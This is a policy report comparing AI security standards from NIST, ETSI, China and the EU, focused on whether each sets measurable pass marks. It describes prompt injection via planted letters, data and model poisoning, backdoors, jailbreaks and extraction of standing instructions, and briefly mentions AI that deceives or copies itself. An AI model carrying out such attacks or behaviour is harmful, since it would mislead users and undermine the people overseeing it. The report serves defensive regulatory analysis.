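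The overlays are still at an early stage. NIST decided to draft them one use at a time, and in January 2026 it published an annotated outline of the one for predictive AI. The benefits office would need the overlay for generative AI or agents. In the next update to its project page, in October, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old wording, so a contract that refers to an overlay should give its number and date as well as its name.

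NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. The overlays are meant to supply the detailed controls. NIST released the profile as a draft for public comment. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has matched its own requirements to the profile and to Singapore's guidelines, which should help suppliers that sell in several countries avoid duplicating work.

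The catalogue method saves effort for organisations whose assessors already know the controls, and a control on permissions needs little change for AI. The method helps less with planted instructions. An assessor can confirm that a penetration test took place, but the general control on penetration testing lets the organisation decide how many attempts to make and what success rate is acceptable, much as ETSI does.

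Letting organisations select their own controls also makes it easy to comply only on paper. NIST lets them use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as apply to them, so a supplier that adopted two controls could truthfully say that it uses the overlays. A buyer should therefore ask which controls the supplier chose, how it filled in the blanks and why it left out the others.

### When a voluntary text becomes binding

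No law obliges the benefits office to follow EN 304 223. In the UK code, "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that have chosen to adopt the code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223, but doing so doesn't make it law. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

A contract can make the standard binding. If the software company agrees to meet EN 304 223 and then gives the assistant excessive permissions, the office can claim a breach of contract. A clause that requires only compliance with EN 304 223 leaves the 23 recommendations optional and sets no pass conditions. The office would do better to name the edition, list the recommendations it wants to make mandatory, such as using independent testers and sharing findings, and attach its own table of tests and pass conditions.

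The standard also extends along chains of contracts. Organisations that use an outside provider "shall" investigate it and "should" ensure that it follows the standard. ETSI's guide advises them to ask cloud and model providers for evidence. If a provider has none, the guide suggests that a small organisation read the provider's documentation and record the findings on a wiki page. That is better than nothing, but every organisation in the chain could review its provider's documentation without anyone having run an attack test.

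Public buyers can go further and make a standard a condition of bidding. EU procurement law requires a buyer that cites a standard to accept equivalent solutions, so a bidder could argue that NIST's controls are equivalent. The office can settle that argument by testing each bidder's product with its own permission tests and attack letters.

Governments sometimes put a voluntary standard into law. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia's security rules for smart devices, which took effect on 4 March 2026, draw on an older ETSI standard, EN 303 645. A legislature that did the same with EN 304 223 would have to decide whether to make each "should" mandatory, because a regulator can't fine anybody for ignoring a recommendation. It would also need to define "required for functionality" and "withstand", or leave the courts to define them after a security failure.

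## Writing a numerical pass mark: China's generative AI standard

ETSI leaves each operator to decide how well an AI system has to resist attack. China's standard for generative AI requires at least 90 per cent of every model's sampled answers to be acceptable. Any inspector can compare a result with that figure, but it covers only a model's answers to a bank of questions, and a service close to the mark can pass or fail by chance.

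### Who has to file a service

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not tools that only a company's own staff use. They don't define "the public". Lawyers disagree about whether the measures cover services sold only to business customers, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

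Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. An app that directly uses a model somebody else has filed needs only registration with the regulator's local branch, a lighter procedure. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a legal commentary, describes a company that assumed its supplier's filing covered its own app, but local inspectors disagreed. The commentary adds that no published rule specifies how much further training means a registered app needs its own filing.

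The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so a provider doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing, which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

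The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security. The drafters' English title uses "security", but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. An English-speaking buyer who reads that a service meets China's "basic security requirements" could easily expect more protection against attackers than the standard provides.

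### Testing the answers

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. Only three of the 31 concern confidentiality as the earlier sections use the term: disclosing trade secrets, infringing privacy and misusing personal information.

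To test a service, assessors need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of risk, every language the service supports and every kind of output. They draw at least 1,000 questions at random and have people judge the model's answers. They also draw at least 1,000 for software to judge, with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

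The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any filter removes or changes it. The mark is therefore less lax than it looks, since users of a filtered service should see fewer bad answers. The test also measures only the model, not the deployment.

A model that refused every question would produce no unacceptable content and score 100 per cent. The standard therefore tests refusals separately, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and on gender and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first and no more than 5 per cent of those from the second.

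The bank of questions that a model should answer focuses on the subjects a cautious provider would be most tempted to have it refuse. The bank doesn't have to include everyday requests, so a low refusal rate on it doesn't show that the service is useful for ordinary work.

Assessors must update all three question banks at least once a month, so the tests should go out of date more slowly than fixed ones would. But the standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It doesn't require the final test to use different questions, so a provider can train a model on questions that will later be used to test it.

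### Checking the training data

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or an open-source dataset, a provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must check each source again and leave out any that exceeds the limit.

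The standard doesn't set a size for these samples, which weakens the rule. If 10 per cent of a website's content is prohibited and the provider checks 20 pages, it has a 39 per cent chance of finding at most one bad page and so staying within the limit. With 1,000 pages, the website would almost never pass. An assessor who later reviews the provider's records will see a percentage for each source and should ask how many pages it is based on.

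The provider must also filter all the data before training. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They also check at least 10 per cent of the data with software, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must be acceptable. The standard doesn't explain why the software check has the higher pass mark, but one possible reason is that software misses some bad items. A classifier that caught only half of the bad items and raised no false alarms would rate 98 per cent of the data acceptable when only 96 per cent was.

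A training set of a billion items can look clean and still contain 40 million prohibited items, or 4 per cent.

Unlike the other checks, those on personal data allow no failures. Assessors sample at least 1,000 items, or 10 per cent, of the training data known to contain personal information and check that the people concerned consented. They do the same for sensitive personal information, which needs separate consent. They then sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data to catch personal information that the provider did not know about or did not declare.

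A sample of 4,000 items is small for detecting rare violations. If one item in 10,000 contained personal information that the provider had no right to use, the sample would include none of these items 67 per cent of the time (0.9999^4000 ≈ 0.67). At that rate, a set of a billion items would contain 100,000 of them.

The main text and the test also differ on what counts as a right to use the data. In CSET's translation, the main text requires the provider to obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances laid down in law, while the test requires consent "or" such circumstances. The test is more realistic, since nobody could obtain consent from everyone named in text collected from the internet. But it leaves the hard question of which other circumstances are good enough to the law.

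### How often a service passes by luck

A service that answers 90 per cent of questions acceptably in the long run will average 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000, but chance will typically move the count by nine or ten in either direction. It needs at least 900 to pass, so it passes a single check about half the time.

The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials, gives the chance for other true rates.

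| True rate of acceptable answers | Passes one check | Passes two independent checks | Passes three independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% | 67% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

One check of 1,000 questions distinguishes well between services with true pass rates of 88 and 92 per cent, but not between those at 89 and 91. Requiring two checks makes the test stricter for services near the mark. A service that exactly meets the 90 per cent requirement will fail at least one of the two checks about 72 per cent of the time, so a careful provider has to aim for 92 per cent or more.

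These figures assume that the two checks are independent and equally accurate, and neither assumption is quite true. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, two random draws of 1,000 will share about 500 questions. If people and software judged the same answers and always agreed, the second check would add nothing, and the service at 90 per cent would pass 53 per cent of the time. The real chance is probably between 28 and 53 per cent.

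Errors by the software can matter more than chance. Suppose the software catches 90 per cent of bad answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. A service with a true rate of 94 per cent will score 89.9 per cent and fail about half the time. If the software instead catches only half of the bad answers and flags no good ones, a service with a true rate of 80 per cent will score 90 per cent and pass about half the time. The manual check would almost certainly stop that service if the people judging the answers are competent and honest. The standard doesn't require anyone to measure the software's error rates.

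A provider that fails can also try again, because the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts or require anyone to report failed ones. A service at 89 per cent has only a 3 per cent chance of passing two independent checks, but if the provider ran the whole test ten times with fresh questions, the service would have about a 25 per cent chance of passing at least once without having improved. A rule-writer could prevent this by requiring providers to announce each test in advance and report every result.

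Another remedy is to apply the mark to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval instead of the measured rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is at least 90 per cent, a service would need about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. However, a decent service with a true rate of 92 per cent would then fail about 30 per cent of the time. Testing more questions reduces both kinds of error but makes more work for the people who judge the answers.

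The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions from each bank. A service that refuses 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse passes that part about 57 per cent of the time. The chance of passing rises to about 98 per cent for a service that refuses 97 per cent of them, and falls to about 3 per cent for one that refuses 92 per cent. The manual check of training data is much more precise because it uses 4,000 items. Data that is 95 per cent clean would pass the 96 per cent mark only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

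### What the average hides

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the test as a whole, not to each type of risk. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 types and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

The standard requires only 60 questions on the three types of risk that concern confidentiality, or about 30 in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 30 unacceptably and 95 per cent of the others acceptably would score about 92 per cent and almost certainly pass. A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this, but it would need far more than 20 questions per type, because 20 are too few to distinguish a 90 per cent rate of acceptable answers from an 80 per cent rate with any confidence.

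A high average is also weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker, who searches for wording that works, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A model that passes with 99 per cent may still be vulnerable to a published jailbreak.

The standard requires providers to monitor model inputs to prevent injection, data theft and adversarial attacks, but it sets no attack test or pass mark for this requirement. Assessors read the provider's documents to check that they include a monitoring system, a method of detecting malicious input, and logs or records. A provider with these documents would pass this check even if its detector caught only one attack in a hundred. In the previous section's terms, the standard sets a measured limit for the content of answers and a process rule for attacks.

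The standard also has no counterpart to ETSI's rule that an AI system should have only the permissions it needs. If the benefits office's original assistant had been a public service in China, it could have answered all 1,000 questions perfectly even with a login that opened every case record.

The drafters could have extended their method to attacks by adding a bank of documents that contain hidden instructions. Setting a single limit for attacks would have been as hard for them as for ETSI, whereas a model that promotes terrorism is unacceptable wherever it runs. That may explain why it was easier to agree on one number for content, but it doesn't explain why the standard omits even a requirement to try some attacks and record the results.

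### From the 2024 versions to the final standard

The standard began as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (CSET translation, 2024), which the national cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. A draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (CSET translation, 2024), followed in May. The draft kept the numbers almost the same but changed their legal weight.

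| | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the 90% mark appears | In the chapter of assessment requirements | Only in an appendix "for reference" | In the main text, with the test method in a reference appendix |
| Checks on answers | People, keywords and a classifier, each with a 90% mark | The same three | People and software, each with a 90% mark |
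| Who assesses | The provider or an outside firm; three responsible managers sign an in-house report | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chips and other supplies | Providers must assess whether the supply is secure and stable | The same | No such clause |

In the final version, the 90 per cent mark and the 5 per cent limit on each data source are requirements. The marks for refusals and for the training data as a whole appear only in the reference appendix. A provider could therefore argue that it meets the standard with a different refusal test, though it would have to persuade the regulator.

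Merging keywords and classifiers into one check made the test slightly easier to pass. If the checks were independent, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers was exactly 90 per cent would have passed the three checks of 2024 about 15 per cent of the time, and would pass the current two about 28 per cent of the time. A service at 92 per cent would nearly always pass either version.

The final text also made the standard easier to apply by giving almost every requirement a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance, which ETSI has yet to do for EN 304 223. It tells providers to inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but assessors check for them by reading plans and records, as they do for injection. It also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device.

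The February document also told providers to watch for long-term dangers, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons. The final standard omits this passage. It also drops the requirement that a service built on another company's foundation model use a filed one, although the filing system still separates services on that basis.

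### Filings and enforcement in 2026

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and 435 applications had completed registration, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported totals of 1,245 and 955 by 31 October 2026 in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps already online must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. The announcement gives no test scores, so a buyer can confirm that a service has been through the procedure but not whether it scored 90 or 99 per cent.

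The regulator began a campaign against abuses of AI in April 2026. Its first targets included failure to file or register, weak content filters and data poisoning. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total covers many kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many providers had failed to file, or whether any had filed and then fallen below the standard's marks. Huawei's app store now checks for filings, which may do more to enforce the rules than occasional inspections, because an unfiled app can lose access to customers.

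In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published findings from that year's inspections of services that had already been filed or registered. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) gives the details. The bureau found that most operators concentrated their protective resources on reducing wrong answers from their models and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data use. This is roughly what one would expect, since the system's clearest numbers concern the content of answers.

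Some models could be manipulated into revealing their standing instructions, personal data or internal passwords. Some interfaces let unauthorised users reach the model, or let users with few privileges carry out sensitive operations. More than 200 services lacked evidence that they had followed China's general cybersecurity grading scheme, which also applies to them. None of these faults would necessarily lower a service's score on the question bank.

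More than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data. One leading developer had left the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers, although under the standard providers should train and assess labellers. It is unclear from the published findings how the police chose the companies, so the 60 per cent figure may not hold for all filed services. The findings do show that a filed service can still have poor practices, either because the original assessment missed something or because the provider's practices changed afterwards. The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of security.

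CSET doubts how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The speed matters because a provider must reassess a model after each important update, and the standard doesn't define "important". The assessment could also become a formality, since a provider can write the question bank, choose the criteria for judging answers and repeat the test until it passes. Several companies that offer generative AI services, including Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, helped draft the standard.

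An inspector could check a provider's result by drawing 1,000 questions from a bank the provider has never had access to. If the provider reported 95 per cent and the inspector measured 88, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, because two samples of 1,000 from the same service rarely differ by more than two or three points. The numerical mark makes this recheck possible, and the Gujarat experiment used the same kind of recheck on pollution readings. An inspector rechecking a provider's protection against injection would have no earlier result to compare with.

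## Writing "appropriate" security into law: the EU AI Act and its draft standard

The European Union's AI Act lists types of attack and requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, but sets no numerical requirement. China's standard sets one for the content of answers but hardly tests resistance to attack. The EU has asked its standards bodies to define "appropriate" in practice. They are running late, which is one reason the EU decided in July 2026 to postpone the cybersecurity requirement by more than a year.

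### What Article 15 requires

The requirement applies only to high-risk AI systems, which the Act divides into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recognising people by their faces, screening job applicants and evaluating claims for public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system belongs to this second group if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessor to check the product.

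The benefits office's assistant summarises letters about claims, which comes close to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The software company could argue that the assistant only does preparatory work for a caseworker's decision and poses no significant risk. The Act allows this exception, but the company would have to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording of Article 15. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to,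 resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

None of this specifies how much security is enough. If 3 per cent of planted letters fool an assistant, one lawyer could call it resilient and another could disagree. "Appropriate" leaves open the level of security and the choice of solutions, and "where appropriate" leaves open whether a provider needs a given measure. The Act is a little more definite about ordinary errors and faults, requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" against them. For attacks it requires resilience without any qualifier, which, taken literally, no language model can deliver.

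Legislators left out a number for much the same reason as ETSI did, since the article covers both face-recognition border gates and programs that sort job applications.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity against which the system has been tested and which the customer can expect, along with any known circumstances that could change that level. But the Act doesn't specify a unit for it. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", without naming cybersecurity. One provider could therefore report the success rate of 400 attacks, while another could write only that the system "underwent security testing". Buyers should insist on a measured result such as the success rate.

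Article 15 puts the duty on the provider, but many weaknesses arise in the deployment. The benefits office set up the login that opened every case record. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions limit the login to the record of the claimant who sent the letter, the office breaks the law by widening it. If the instructions don't cover the login, the office and the software company can each blame the other.

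### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, written at the Commission's request, that companies can use to show that they comply with an EU law. It takes six steps to produce one:

1. The Commission requests the standard. It adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The request covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity.
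2. Experts draft the text. For AI they work in a joint committee, JTC 21, which draws them from industry, universities and civil society groups.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and partner organisations such as trade unions can also comment, as adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post about another AI standard.
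4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, a system that conforms to the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity.

The presumption means that authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirement unless they can show that it doesn't. It extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Nobody has to use the standard, but a provider that doesn't must describe what it does instead, and has to convince the authorities that this is enough. Most providers will therefore want to use it, so the standard's drafters will decide much of what "appropriate" means. (In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about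 their work.)

If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, the Commission can write common specifications itself, but only when no suitable standard is in the Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable time. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their process for AI standards. If the enquiry vote is positive, they can skip the formal vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves months, but a weak clause that a national body finds during the enquiry may be published anyway. CEN and CENELEC also set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI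 standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they also put off new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

One AI standard has completed the whole process. EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, the policies and procedures a provider uses to ensure it complies with the Act. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It gives no such presumption for Article 15, so following it is not evidence that a product resists attack.

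### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard meant to support Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Its public sample contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. The requirements are only in the full draft, which is listed from 149.80 euros in the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The sample's headings and page numbers still show which subjects the draft covers and at what length.

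The clauses follow an order similar to the assessor's work in the earlier sections. The provider determines the circumstances in which the system will run, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decides which risks matter and which it can accept. It then chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft covers the five problems named in Article 15. The contents list doesn't link the tests to the problems, so the last column of the table is inferred from the headings.

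| Problem | What the draft means by it | Probable test |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data that the system looks up while it works | Poisoning resistance |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating the model's parameters, design, training or ready-made components | Poisoning resistance |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Inputs that make the system behave wrongly | Adversarial testing |
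| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or inferring training data, model parameters or standing instructions | Confidentiality testing |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in a model's design or settings that attackers can exploit | Model or algorithm exploitation |

For each problem, the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. A provider that trains on the benefits office's archive might prevent data poisoning by letting only a few employees edit the archive. It might detect poisoning by searching for odd phrases that always precede a favourable summary, respond by halting the training, and resolve the problem by deleting the planted letters and training again. The draft defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences over time. Having a caseworker check the documents on file would be a control, because it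 limits the harm from planted letters that nobody found.

Prompt injection fits awkwardly into this scheme. The draft defines both direct and indirect injection, but Article 15 doesn't name either. The draft's clause on threats to generative AI, which starts on page 35, has no separate headings for the five types of measure. It is at most about a page long, while each of the five problems has about two or three pages. A letter with hidden instructions might also count as model evasion, or even as data poisoning, since the draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that the system retrieves. Providers may therefore disagree about which measures they need against prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first among risks for language model applications.

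The clause on testing is about three pages long, and its headings are encouraging. They cover the events that call for a new test, red teaming, and what the tester assumes the attacker knows. That assumption matters because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined by letting attackers adapt to them. If the standard makes providers state it, buyers will at least be able to tell when a test assumed an attacker who knew little about the defence.

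The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers and passwords, on the grounds that other standards cover it. But Article 15(5) doesn't make this distinction, and an outsider with a stolen password can also alter a system's outputs. A 2022 draft of the Commission's request also covered attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure", as quoted in BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the proposal that started the work. Since a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for what it covers, a provider that follows prEN 18282 will need other evidence for the rest. An annex will list the parts of the Act that the standard aims to cover, and buyers should read it before relying on a claim of conformity.

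### Whether the criteria can be objective

According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". An objective criterion should lead two competent assessors to the same verdict. Two principles in the introduction seem to make this difficult. Principle 4 is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack. Under Principle 3, a provider can use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in its technical documentation.

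Principle 4 is compatible with objective criteria. For example, the criterion "at most 1 per cent of these 1,000 attacks may succeed" allows some risk, and anybody can check whether a system meets it.

Principle 3 is harder to reconcile. The exception is sensible because some techniques don't yet work for every kind of system. Differential privacy, for example, can make a large model's predictions too imprecise to use. But the provider makes the first judgement about what is attainable, and has a financial interest in deciding that an expensive measure is not. Two providers with similar products could then apply different measures and both claim to follow the standard. To prevent this, somebody independent would have to read the justifications, but for most systems nobody outside the company has to do so before the product goes on sale.

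The wording of the scope clause raises a similar problem. Whether a solution achieves a "given" goal can be judged objectively, but someone has to set the goal. The contents list suggests that the provider will. The clause on acceptance criteria starts on page 39, as do the two clauses before it and the two headings after it, so it is probably no longer than a few paragraphs. That is too short to set pass marks for five kinds of problem across products as different as medical devices and hiring software, so the clause more likely requires providers to set their own.

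*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that a standard can't mandate specific security measures for every AI system. It argues that a standard can still define security objectives and how to verify them through testing, mainly for the whole system rather than the model alone. The brief also says that requirements should be precise enough for others to verify, and that a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity.

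The standard could meet this test without a universal number by requiring providers to write down their attacks and pass mark before testing, which the European standard EN 304 223 doesn't do. The public sample doesn't show whether the draft includes this requirement. If it doesn't, providers could choose a pass mark after they have the results, and unlike in EN 304 223, this weakness would have legal force.

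### Who checks compliance

Article 43 lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. For seven of the eight categories of use in Annex III, including employment and public benefits, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It must keep the documents for ten years. An authority can demand them, along with any logs the provider controls, but usually does so only after the system is in use.

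The remaining category is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. A provider that has not applied them, or has applied only some, must use a notified body. The same happens if the standards don't exist. Without a cited standard on cybersecurity, then, it seems that no biometrics provider can choose internal control. (Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the supervisory authority does the notified body's job.)

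AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the product's own law. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers can do so only if the standards or common specifications they apply also cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Providers can choose any notified body, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. The EU has some safeguards against lenient assessors that Gujarat's old system lacked in practice. A notified body that refuses to approve a quality management system has to tell the others, so a provider can't hide the refusal from the next one it tries. National authorities must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation of a notified body that fails in its duties, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a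 body's competence. But Article 43 doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the tests, which the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for systems in Annex III and five for products, but a system's model can change long before then. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change that the provider foresaw in its first assessment does not count as one. A provider could argue that it had planned to replace the model and so needs no new assessment, even if the new model is easier to manipulate.

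The Commission can extend checks by notified bodies to the other seven categories. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. There is little evidence on either point because the duties don't yet apply.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and cybersecurity certificates

A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through other EU laws, most importantly the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Since July 2026 the AI Act has included a cross-reference to that act. If a high-risk AI system falls under both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, authorities must deem it to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*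 (2026), add that this holds only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

This spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it doesn't define how much security is enough. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, based on the product's risks. Under its recitals, manufacturers of high-risk AI should consider attacks such as data poisoning in their risk assessment, but the recitals don't set a minimum level of security. The first standard to support that law came out only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

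| Route | Legal effect for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity | Only for what the standard covers, and no cybersecurity standard is in the Official Journal yet |
| Common specifications | The same presumption | The Commission can use them only as a last resort |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities deem the system compliant | Only if the product falls under that law, and as far as the manufacturer's declaration goes |
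| EU cybersecurity certificate or statement of conformity | Presumption of conformity | Only for the parts that the certificate or statement covers |
| The provider's own method | None | The provider has to prove that its method is good enough |

The certificates come from schemes under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. A statement of conformity under these schemes is the manufacturer's own declaration, so this route doesn't always involve an outside assessor. A certificate may also predate a product's AI features. One that covers only a document system's encryption and login doesn't show that the system's AI assistant ignores planted instructions.

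### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre reported that work on the standards was slower than expected, and said it was crucial to publish them well before that date. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue page for the cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, the draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025 but went only on 7 May 2026. That was too late for the standard to be cited by August.

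Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. The authorities were still not all in place in October 2026, according to the legal consultant Andres Ojaver, quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

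The case for the delay is strongest for companies that need the standards to assess themselves. Without them, every biometrics provider would have had to find a notified body at once, while member states were still setting up the authorities that designate those bodies. Other providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" means, and might have had to redo their work once the standard appeared. Authorities in different countries could also have interpreted the word differently, a risk the regulation's recitals mention.

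However, Article 15 doesn't depend on a standard. A provider could have written a threat model, attacked its own system and documented the results in August 2026, using EN 304 223 or NIST's catalogue as a guide. Companies that prepared in time now compete with others that haven't had to. If the final standard lets each provider set its own pass mark, providers will get a list of steps and a legal presumption of conformity but will still have to decide how much security is enough. The wait may therefore bring less clarity on cybersecurity than its supporters expect.

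The delay also permanently exempts some systems. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start. Under the regulation's recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could qualify. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but the exemption gives providers a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would improve security.

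On balance, a short delay was hard to avoid for biometrics and products. It was less necessary for the other Annex III systems, whose providers assess themselves with or without a standard. Legislators could have set different dates for the two groups, or required providers to publish the attacks they had tried and the results, which would have given deployers some evidence during the extra 16 months. Data protection law still requires organisations to protect personal data during the delay. That duty covers leaks from the benefits office's assistant but not every false summary.

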